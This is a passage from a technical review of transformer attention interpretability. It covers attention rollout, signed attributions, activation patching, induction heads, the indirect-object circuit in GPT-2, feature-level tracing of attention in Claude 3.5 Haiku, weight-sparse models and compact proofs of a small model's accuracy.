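In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out that the proof overlooks a limit on which weights a head can produce, because its scores are products of queries and keys. With keys of length 64, the matrix of scores has rank at most 64, which excludes many of Brunner and colleagues' alternatives. The weights are therefore closer to unique than the proof suggested, though still not unique in general. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest using shorter keys, or values as long as the token vectors, and report no loss of performance on ten text classification datasets.

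These theorems show that nobody could work out the weights from the head's output, but anyone who runs the model can see the weights directly. The real problem for a heat map is that some of the differences it displays don't affect anything the model computes later.

### Positions that no longer stand for their words

An attention heat map labels each position with its input word. Brunner and colleagues tested how well this label fits the vectors inside BERT by using gradients to estimate each input word's share of every vector. The median share of a position's own word was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the twelfth. At 30 per cent of positions in the last two layers, another word had a larger share than the position's own word.

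A learned linear map followed by a search for the nearest match recovered the original word from the last layer's vector 93 per cent of the time. The word is therefore still a reasonable label for the vector, but a large weight in a late layer may reflect information from elsewhere in the text.

Attention rollout tries to correct for this by following the weights back through the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced it. In the usual version, one averages the attention patterns of a layer's heads to get $\bar A$, mixes this equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

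$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)} .$$

In an example with two tokens and two layers, the first position in the second layer gives 0.8 of its weight to itself and 0.2 to the second position, so a heat map of that layer would mostly highlight the first token. But in the first layer, the first position gave 0.8 to the second token, and the second position gave 0.4 to the first token. After averaging each layer's weights with the identity matrix, the first layer's rows are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), and the second layer's first row is (0.9, 0.1). The first token's share is then $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.56$, and the second token's is 0.44.

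Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each input token. Its computing time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, while rollout's grows with the square, so attention flow is impractical for large language models.

Rollout assumes that vectors mix in exactly the proportions of the attention weights. It leaves out the values and the feed-forward layers, and it splits the mix equally between attention and the residual stream by convention, without measuring their actual shares. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout also gives the same result whichever label one wants to explain. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for the rollout matrix, not for what happens to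 the model's internal vectors, which is about as much as the method can support.

Attention rollout has performed poorly so far on models that generate text. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a rival method, compared both methods' explanations with labelled objects in images and labelled answers in text. Rollout scored 43.6 for precision on images and 23.1 on text, while the rival method scored 65.5 and 73.7. Rollout was designed for classifiers and had to be adapted for the test. It put large false signals on the last image patches, perhaps because of the causal mask. Agreement with human labels also measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since a model can be right for reasons that no annotator would mark.

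### Whether a token counted for or against the decision

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that the model decided as it did despite a token. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, study a classifier that is simple enough to show exactly what is missing. It has one attention layer followed by a linear output, and it calls a text positive if its score is above zero. With one head, the score is

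$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(w \cdot v_t),$$

where $w$ contains the output layer's parameters. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $w \cdot v_t$ is −1, 4 and 0. Their contributions are −0.6, 1.2 and 0, so the text is positive. The heat map would highlight the first token, which counted against that decision.

They derived formulas for what other explanation methods return on this model and compared the results. One method, LIME, deletes random words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the score. In their example, a film-review classifier gave its largest attention weight to "popular", while every other method ranked another word higher. All the methods identified "questionable" as important, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input showed that it counted against a positive review. They conclude that such methods reveal more than the weights do,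 but warn that the methods also have flaws, such as testing the model on texts unlike any in its training data.

Multiplying each weight by its gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the weight rises, takes little computation and recovers the sign of a token's contribution. In Lopardo and colleagues' one-head model, the gradient equals $w \cdot v_t$, so the product is exactly the token's contribution. In deeper models, the product is only an approximation. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) combines this product with a method similar to rollout. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) describes the procedure as multiplying each head's weights by their gradients, setting negative products to zero and averaging over the heads. If $G^{(\ell)}$ is the result for layer $\ell$, the explanation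 starts with $R = I$ and each layer updates it to $R + G^{(\ell)} R$. This version again shows no negative contributions, but it removes many of the tokens that counted against the prediction. Unlike rollout, it can give a different map for each label.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested whether the sign of a token's weight in an explanation matches the token's effect on the model's prediction. For each input, they removed the token with the largest weight in absolute value. If that weight was positive, the model's confidence in its prediction should fall. They counted a violation whenever the confidence moved in the opposite direction from the one the sign implied.

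| Explanation | Yelp reviews | News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

In 40 per cent of questions about images, the part of the picture with the most attention made the model less confident in its answer. Raw attention weights still did well on some of the usual tests of faithfulness, which check whether a token has a large effect but not whether it raises or lowers confidence. Multiplying the weights by vector length, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, doesn't show the direction of the effect, because neither weights nor lengths are ever negative.

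This test favours the gradient, because the gradient estimates the effect of a small change and the test measures the same kind of effect for a large one. The method was also less reliable on transformers, where violations were 14 percentage points more common than in the simpler models. Violations rose as Liu and colleagues added layers, which suggests that the figures of 2 to 6 per cent wouldn't apply to a language model with dozens of layers.

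### Results on large language models

Two preprints from 2026 compared attention weights with what large language models then did. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models sometimes use a word after being told not to. Among the prompts where most failures occurred, the words "Do not" received no less attention when the model failed than when it complied (0.6 per cent in both cases). The forbidden word received 1.1 per cent in failures and 1.2 per cent in successes.

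*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted five kinds of message into a model's context after its performance had broken down, and measured how much attention each message received. Only one kind changed the model's behaviour, and it was not the kind that received the most attention. Messages with more surprising wording received more attention. The comparison covers only 36 matched cases and a single layer.

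Both studies averaged the weights over all heads in a layer. If one head out of 32 moved its entire weight to "Do not" when the model complied, the layer's average weight on those words would rise by only about three percentage points, and averaging over many layers would shrink the difference further. The results are therefore good evidence against explaining behaviour with average attention, which many heat maps show, but they don't rule out that a few specific heads determined whether the model complied.

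### When the weights are informative

A small weight supports a firmer conclusion than a large one. By the removal formula above, removing a token with a weight of 0.01 can change a head's output by at most 0.02 if no two values differ by more than 2. This limit applies only to one head and to the vector at that token's position, because information from the token may have reached other positions in earlier layers. Small weights also add up, so 500 tokens with weights of 0.001 make up half of the head's total weight. This may be why Serrano and Smith had to remove so many words before some predictions changed.

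Large weights are most informative when training with equal weights would clearly reduce accuracy, when each vector still mainly represents its own word, and when a few words decide the answer. The diabetes records meet the first and third conditions, and the models without an encoder meet the second. A long prompt to a deep language model may well meet none of them. An engineer can test the first condition by retraining with equal weights, which is practical for a small classifier but usually takes too much compute for a large language model. In a transformer, multiplying the weights by vector lengths or gradients removes some of the known errors.

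Attention weights can also help describe a model in general rather than explain one decision. Research that Lopardo and colleagues review found that attention in BERT and GPT-2 often follows grammatical structure, such as the link between a verb and its object. But they also cite experiments on nested brackets in which a transformer was highly accurate even though one layer's attention pattern was nearly random. The tidiness of a pattern therefore doesn't prove whether the model depends on it or has learned the rule. Finding out whether a head matters for a decision requires changing the head's output and checking whether the decision changes.

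## Tracing a decision through attention heads

The architecture of a standard transformer gives a stronger reason to learn from attention than the attention weights do. Only attention moves information between positions, and the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. That vector initially represents only the last token, so information from any other token that affects the prediction must arrive through attention heads, possibly in several steps. Following the heads backwards from the output should therefore reveal the route that information took.

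Softmax gives every earlier token a positive weight, so strictly speaking every token could have influenced the decision through every head. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and in each layer information can pass through any of the heads or stay in the residual stream. That makes $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, possible chains. Tracing is useful only if a few of these chains account for most of the effect.

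An earlier head can affect a later one by changing its values, queries or keys, which Elhage and colleagues call V-, Q- and K-composition respectively. Changing the values affects what the later head moves, while changing the queries or keys affects where it attends. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention patterns together, follows only V-composition. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, K-composition mattered most.

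### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest test of a route is to ablate a head and see whether the decision changes. Setting the head's output to zero can be misleading, because later layers may rely on a constant part of it. Suppose a head adds between 4.8 and 5.2 along some direction, depending on the input. Zeroing the output removes the whole amount, which may disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the input. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs, which removes only the part that varies.

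Activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of the model into another, allows a more specific test because the two inputs can differ in a single respect. The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences with two names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper measured the logit difference, which is the right name's input to the final softmax minus the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

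To test one head, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", and save the head's output at the last position.
3. Run the original sentence again with the saved output in place of the head's own, and let the later layers recompute.
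4. Compare the two logit differences, and average the change over many sentences.

The second sentence repeats no name, so the saved output lacks the information the task needs. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 1.5 (invented figures), the head clearly matters here. If it barely changes, either the head plays no part or something else has made up for its loss.

The change in step 3 includes any effect that passes through later heads. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which sends the substituted output only to a chosen target, such as the logits or the queries of particular heads, without passing it through other attention heads on the way. This distinguishes a head that writes the answer from one that affects where another head attends.

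### Induction heads

The best-understood route through attention heads involves only two heads. Elhage and colleagues found it in a model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and named the second head an induction head. For example, the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" should continue with "Sally".

In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Sally" attends to the token before it and adds a copy of "Aunt" to the vector at "Sally". In the second layer, the induction head at the final "Aunt" has a query that matches keys carrying "Aunt" as the previous token. It therefore attends to "Sally", and its OV circuit makes "Sally" more likely as the next word. If $x_{j-1}W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ is what the first head wrote at position $j$, the part of the induction head's score that does the matching is

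$$\frac{x_i\,W_{QK}\,\big(x_{j-1}W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\big)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

An induction head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is large when the token before position $j$ is the same as the token at position $i$. If nothing matches, the head attends to the first token of the text and does almost nothing, like the attention sinks described earlier. The rule works for any pair of tokens, and these heads continued sequences of random tokens that they could not have learned as phrases. A one-layer model can't implement the rule in this way because it has no earlier head to put the previous token into the keys.

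In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which they define as a model's better predictions later in a text. They studied 34 transformers and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. To find induction heads in larger models, they tested behaviour on repeated random sequences. An induction head had to attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and raise that token's probability.

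"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. The probability the model gave the later token rose from at most 1.2 times that of the earlier one to about 1.5 times. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models developed neither until the researchers mixed each token's key with the previous token's, which supplied information that normally comes from an earlier layer. In-context learning then appeared in these models too.

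Ablation gave the most direct evidence. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, so they relied on induction heads forming at about the same time as in-context learning improved. They point out that something else could explain this timing. For example, training might reach a point where the model can first combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms.

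Later work has partly filled the gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all the induction heads in models that had to predict artificial token sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and dropped sharply but stayed above chance in a model with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect, so general damage from zeroing doesn't explain the result. But the task rewards the kind of matching that induction heads do, and predicting ordinary text may depend on them less.

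Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, examined why training produces induction heads. They proved that, for a simplified task and a modified transformer, training moves the parameters within only 19 dimensions. In experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head. The time until it appeared grew with the square of the text's length.

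### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues traced a longer route by starting at the output and repeatedly looking for heads that directly affected the ones they had already found. They found 26 heads in seven classes. The table shows what each class does in the sentence about Mary and John. The first number in a head's name is its layer and the second is its position in that layer, both counted from zero.

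| Heads | Attend from | Attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | Add "John" to the vector at "went" |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | The same |
| S-inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | Last token | Second "John" | Change the name movers' queries so that they avoid "John" |
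| Name mover (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | Last token | "Mary" | Raise the probability of the attended name |
| Negative name mover (10.7, 11.10) | Last token | "Mary" | Lower it |
| Backup name mover | Last token | Varies | Copy the name if the name movers are removed |

The name movers gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.59, but that alone doesn't show that they copy it. To test for copying, the researchers multiplied the vectors of many names by each head's OV matrix and converted the results into predictions. For the name movers, the original name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

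Patching also showed that the duplicate-token and induction heads mostly pass on a position, not a name. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with ones from sentences where the first "John" stood elsewhere, the logit difference fell at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same place had less than 8 per cent of that effect. The induction heads here therefore do a different job from the one they are named for, which their attention patterns alone would not show.

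Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's, which they report as 87 per cent faithfulness. The circuit identifies the wrong name by detecting that it is repeated, so they predicted that repeating the right name as well would cause errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 scored the wrong name higher than the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent before. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this attack without the circuit.

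"Interpretability in the Wild" leaves a large gap in its account because it doesn't explain what the feed-forward layers do. The model could still do the task without any one of these layers except the first, but it failed completely without all the layers after the first. The paper also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

The task is still a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured GPT-2's accuracy on it at 79.7 per cent, well below the 99.3 per cent reported by Wang and colleagues, probably because Wang and colleagues only checked whether the right name scored higher than the wrong one. The circuit is so well known that GPT-5 described its main parts, apparently from memory, in an answer printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). An AI agent that appears to discover this circuit may therefore only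 be recalling it.

### When other heads take over

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the name to the output. The researchers selected the eight strongest and called them backup name movers. They guess that the model learned this redundancy from dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training.

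Ablation can badly underestimate a head's part in a decision because other heads may compensate when it is removed. If a head contributes 2.0 to a logit difference and another head contributes an extra 1.8 once the first is gone, the measured effect is 0.2. Path patching avoids some of this error because it can measure what a head writes directly to the output.

Measuring faithfulness doesn't reveal the problem either. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads, and its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the more complete circuit. They therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. The results stayed close when they removed random heads or whole classes of heads. But a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal made the results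 differ by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Most of those sets mixed heads from several classes in ways that nobody has explained.

### One head with several functions, and one function in several heads

A circuit shows what its heads do on one kind of sentence. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) looked at what single heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do across ordinary text. Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the company's lightweight production model.

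Earlier work had identified one head as part of a mechanism that measures the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that it also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and connects the pieces of long words. These three behaviours covered most of the examples they saw, and the head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for each behaviour.

A head can combine unrelated functions like this and still let later layers distinguish them, because it writes in many directions and can reserve different ones for different functions. A single neuron in a feed-forward layer writes in only one direction, so the outputs of other neurons are needed to determine which of its meanings applies. But ablating the head to study line widths also removes its effect on years and long words.

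The opposite case, attention superposition, is harder to study. Here a function is spread over several heads and is not recognisable in any one of them. Researchers can produce forms of it in toy models. Luger and colleagues suspect that it also occurs in real models, but they know of no confirmed example in a real large language model. This is only weak evidence that it is absent, since a method that examines one head at a time would miss it.

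### Explaining why a head attends where it does

An attention pattern shows where a head attends, but not why. Anthropic's first method for tracing decisions in Claude 3.5 Haiku had the same gap. It replaces the model's feed-forward layers with learned features, each of which responds to something recognisable, such as the name "Sally", and then graphs how the features affect one another. To keep these effects linear, the method freezes the attention patterns. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had used the same linearity to trace features through OV circuits with one forward and one backward pass. For the text about Aunt Sally, the resulting graph shows that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", but not why it attended there.

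Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to the scores. They wrote the residual stream itself as a sum of features, which here are learned directions, plus an error. If the query's position has features $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and the key's position has features $g_j$ with strengths $b_j$, the score before scaling is

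$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i\,b_j\; f_i\,W_{QK}\,g_j^{\top} \;+\; \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

Each term belongs to one pair of features, and a researcher can list the pairs by size. When the model had to continue "Aunt Mary" in a text containing "Aunt Mary Sue", the list contained two separate matches. The numbers in this table are invented, but the pattern is the one Kamath and colleagues report.

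| | Key: follows "Mary" | Key: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Query: name of an aunt or uncle | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The pairs add up to 5.3, nearly all of it from the two matches. A second calculation shows which heads carried an effect from one feature to another. For a feature $v_s$ at one position and a feature $v_t$ at a later one in the next layer, with strengths $a_s$ and $a_t$, head $h$ contributes

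$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_s\,W_{OV}^{h}\,v_t^{\top}\big)\,A^{h}_{ts},$$

where $A^{h}_{ts}$ is its attention weight. The calculation covers one layer at a time, because the number of chains grows exponentially with depth.

In the text about Aunt Sally, the heads that copied the name attended partly to any name and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from these heads' keys, the model stopped copying the name and suggested other typical names for aunts. They had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads. Changing fewer than half as many was enough if they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, so heads in this model also compensate for one another.

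When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and another group does so if they clash. Contrary to what the researchers expected, the model doesn't seem to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with "yellow". Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

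The method leaves much unexplained. In a multiple-choice question, it showed that heads attend to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature changed the model's answer. But it couldn't show how the model computes the feature, because error terms, the part of the vectors that the learned features fail to reproduce, obscured that step. The method also explains scores, not attention weights. A head may attend to a token mainly because other tokens scored badly, and the researchers have no automatic way to find such cases.

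### Four heads examined closely

Luger and colleagues used the same feature pairs on individual heads. The results for their four case studies get progressively less complete.

| Head | What they found | What was left over |
|---|---|---|
| Loose induction | Matches rhyming sounds at line ends, then copies the line break | Little; this case worked from start to finish |
| Line width | Three unrelated functions | It responds strongly only to years from 1000 to 1986, which none of the analysis had predicted |
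| Answer selection | Attends to content that earlier layers have marked as relevant | No description precise enough to test |
| Same-set suppression | Connects a place with something that doesn't belong to it | Many ordinary examples that don't clearly fit |

To test the last head, the researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of them was foreign. In 98 per cent of these, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. A much more confusing example came from ordinary text, where the head gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08. A heat map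 would have shown the strong link between "Ivory" and "a", but not the copied information.

### Sparse replacements for an attention layer

If heads are the wrong units, researchers could try to learn better ones. For feed-forward layers, they already have transcoders, which replace a layer with many simple units, only a few of them active at once. Anthropic's first tracing method used these replacements. Luger and colleagues say that nobody knows how to do the same for attention, and they discuss three attempts. Sparse autoencoders learn features from the attention layer's outputs. Multi-token transcoders replace the layer but keep the original attention patterns. Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, learns new patterns as well.

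In all three methods, each unit writes in only one direction. This can separate a head's unrelated functions and bring together a function spread over several heads. But an induction head can copy any word, which takes many directions, so these methods split one simple rule into many units. The circuits that determine where the units attend also remain as complicated as before. Kamath and colleagues tried the first two methods in their tracing work and found that errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the result. They instead used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, which handled the feed-forward layers less cleanly.

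### Models trained to have readable circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead of the method of tracing it. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each part connects to few others.

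The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they mean-ablated as much of the model as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task. The researchers then chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, which took about a day each.

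| Task | How the circuit works | Connections of its parts to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string | A feed-forward layer marks quotation marks and their type; one head copies the type to the end | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Close a list | One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text; a second applies a threshold | 283, and 1,217 more from parts left out of the description |
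| Recall a variable's type | One head copies the variable's name to its definition; a second finds it there and copies the type | 100 |

The third circuit is close to an induction head, since one head writes a name where another can match it. The second circuit takes an average, so its signal is diluted as the number of tokens grows. Two open brackets among ten tokens give a signal of 0.2, but two among forty give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence for an explanation than faithfulness on the original task, because the researchers used the explanation to predict failures they had not yet seen, including in models they had not analyzed.

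The last column of the table shows how much the explanations leave out. The parts of even the simplest circuit have 32 connections that the circuit doesn't use, and the researchers doubt that they could have traced the other two circuits without knowing the task in advance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines the same kind of model weight by weight and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have their own explanation. This is not true of Pythia-70m, the ordinary model it used for comparison.

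Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have not kept them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing four-layer model, and trained maps between the two. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model and mapped the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second experiment of this kind had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to explain a frontier model fully in this way, but suggest a sparse model could cover one narrow and important behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

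### How much of a frontier model's attention researchers can explain

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much of a frontier model's attention researchers can explain, but on this evidence it is close to zero. The indirect-object circuit includes 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18 per cent, but the account covers only what those heads do in one type of sentence. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was never Anthropic's largest model, researchers have traced a handful of decisions and studied four heads closely, and they describe only one of those four cases as straightforward throughout.

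The prospects are better for single decisions, where researchers can find heads that matter, partly explain why those heads attend where they do, and confirm the explanation by changing the features involved. A successful trace is evidence that one route contributed to a decision. Showing that no other route did is much harder, because researchers must rule out backup heads, error terms and effects spread too thinly over many heads to notice.

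## Proofs that use an account of what the heads do

A traced circuit can be useful even if it leaves most of a model unexplained, but a proof about the model has to bound what every unexplained part could do. The relaxation-based verifiers described earlier get these bounds from general facts about softmax and products, without an account of what the model has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how a small transformer does its task and then used that explanation to shorten a proof of its accuracy.

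The longest proof runs the model on every possible input and needs no explanation of how the model works. Someone who knows which inputs the model treats alike can check a few of those instead of all of them.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

The model takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It has one attention head, no feed-forward layer and no normalisation, and its vectors have 32 entries. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random inputs. On average, the copies gave the correct output for 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs.

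The model is small enough to write out both circuits in full. The QK circuit becomes a 64-by-64 table of attention scores, with one score for each pairing of a possible final number with a number it could attend to. The scores hardly depend on the final number, but they rise by about 1.24 whenever the attended number rises by 1, so 40 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as 39. Removing the effect of the numbers' order on the scores left the accuracy practically unchanged.

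The OV circuit gives a second table, which shows how attending to each number changes the logit of each possible answer. Attending to a number mostly raises that number's own logit, by about 21.7 more than the average alternative. This copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest number is that small in only about 0.01 per cent of inputs.

With these averages, if the input is 12, 7, 40, 39, the head gives 40 a weight of 0.775, 39 a weight of 0.225, and the other two almost nothing. The answer "40" then leads "39" by about $(0.775 - 0.225) \times 21.7 = 11.9$. If the input is 40, 39, 39, 39, the three copies of 39 together get a weight of 0.466 and the lead shrinks to 1.5. The final number also affects the output directly through the residual stream, and the entries for this effect are around 2.5 in size, which could be enough to reverse a lead that small. Inputs with other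 numbers close to the largest are therefore harder for the model to answer correctly and harder to cover in a proof.

### Shorter proofs with weaker guarantees

Each proof consists of a theorem, which holds for any weights in this architecture, and a calculation on the weights of one trained model. The theorem guarantees that the result of the calculation is never higher than the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

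| Proof | What it checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every input | $2^{47}$ (141 trillion) | 99.92% (exact) |
| Cubic | Every combination of largest, final and one other number | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Only two of these numbers at a time | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic proof relies on the form of attention. Take the input 12, 40, 30, 7 and one wrong answer. Multiplying the lead of "40" over that answer by the softmax's denominator gives a sum of the same sign with one term for each number, as in the earlier method for a fixed query. Let $R$ be the part that comes from 40 and the final 7, and $w(12)$ and $w(30)$ the other two terms. If the model is right on 12, 40, 12, 7 and on 30, 40, 30, 7, then

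$$R + 2w(12) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad R + 2w(30) > 0, \quad\text{so}\quad R + w(12) + w(30) > 0 .$$

The last inequality is the average of the other two, so the proof only has to cover inputs in which all the numbers except the largest and the final one are equal. This argument leaves out the small effect of position, which Gross and colleagues allow for by assuming the worst possible order of the numbers.

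The number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, regardless of input length. They repeated the experiment on 604 more models with longer inputs. With 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, but the cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4 per cent. Random sampling gave an estimate of 99.5 per cent for these models' actual accuracy.

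A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers, so it relies on the head attending more to larger numbers. If the largest number is 40 and the proof uses a gap of 5, it treats all numbers up to 35 as one group. It assumes that the group draws the most attention and does the most harm that any member could, even if those two worst cases come from different numbers. The proof counts inputs that also contain a number from 36 to 39 as errors, although the model gets most of them right.

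Much of the remaining guarantee depends on how the proof combines its bounds. Suppose a proof needs the lowest possible total of two quantities. The first is 10 or −10, depending on the largest number. The second always cancels the first, except for an extra 1 or −1 that depends on another number. The total can't be below −1, but minimising the two quantities separately gives −10 and −11, a total of −21. Moving the second quantity's average for each largest number into the first before minimising cancels the large parts and gives −1. Without this step, the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent, and the proof takes about as much computation.

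Gross and colleagues tried 100 sub-cubic variants. Some replace the QK table with a single pattern, "larger numbers get higher scores", and bound the remainder. The approximation is good because the strongest pattern in the table is about 620 times as strong as the next. The best of these variants guaranteed 67.5 per cent accuracy. Variants that also avoided multiplying out the matrices for the remainder guaranteed only about 30 per cent. The number of operations they need grows more slowly with the size of the model, but at this size they saved hardly any. Every variant computed the full OV table, because the researchers had no explanation of how its matrices work together to copy numbers.

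They suggest using such proofs to grade explanations, since a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee. Some evidence supports this. Brute force treats the model as a table of about a billion unexplained numbers, one for each pair of input and answer, whereas the cubic proof needs only about 16,000. In one class of proofs, differences in how closely models' QK tables followed the single pattern accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee. However, the bookkeeping step above doubled the guarantee without changing the count of unexplained numbers, so a weak guarantee can also mean that nobody has found the right algebra.

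An engineer who only wants the average accuracy on random inputs would do better to test a random sample, as Gross and colleagues did for the longer inputs. Unlike sampling, their proofs divide the inputs into groups and certify whole groups as correct, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses inputs from those groups. As with other verifiers, the theorem applies to real-number arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave the difference from floating-point arithmetic to future work.

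### Why unexplained noise is expensive

A proof has to cover the worst case for anything that hasn't been calculated. If 100 errors of size 0.1 have random signs, their total is typically around 1, but if the signs haven't been calculated, the proof has to allow for a total of 10.

The QK table is a product of four matrices. In one of the models, Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix and found that the product of what was left could change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85, before the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. To get that figure, they had to multiply out the matrices, which a short proof is meant to avoid. A limit based on the largest factor by which the whole product can stretch a vector is 10.7. Multiplying the largest stretch factors of the four separate matrices takes even less computation and gives a limit of about 43.

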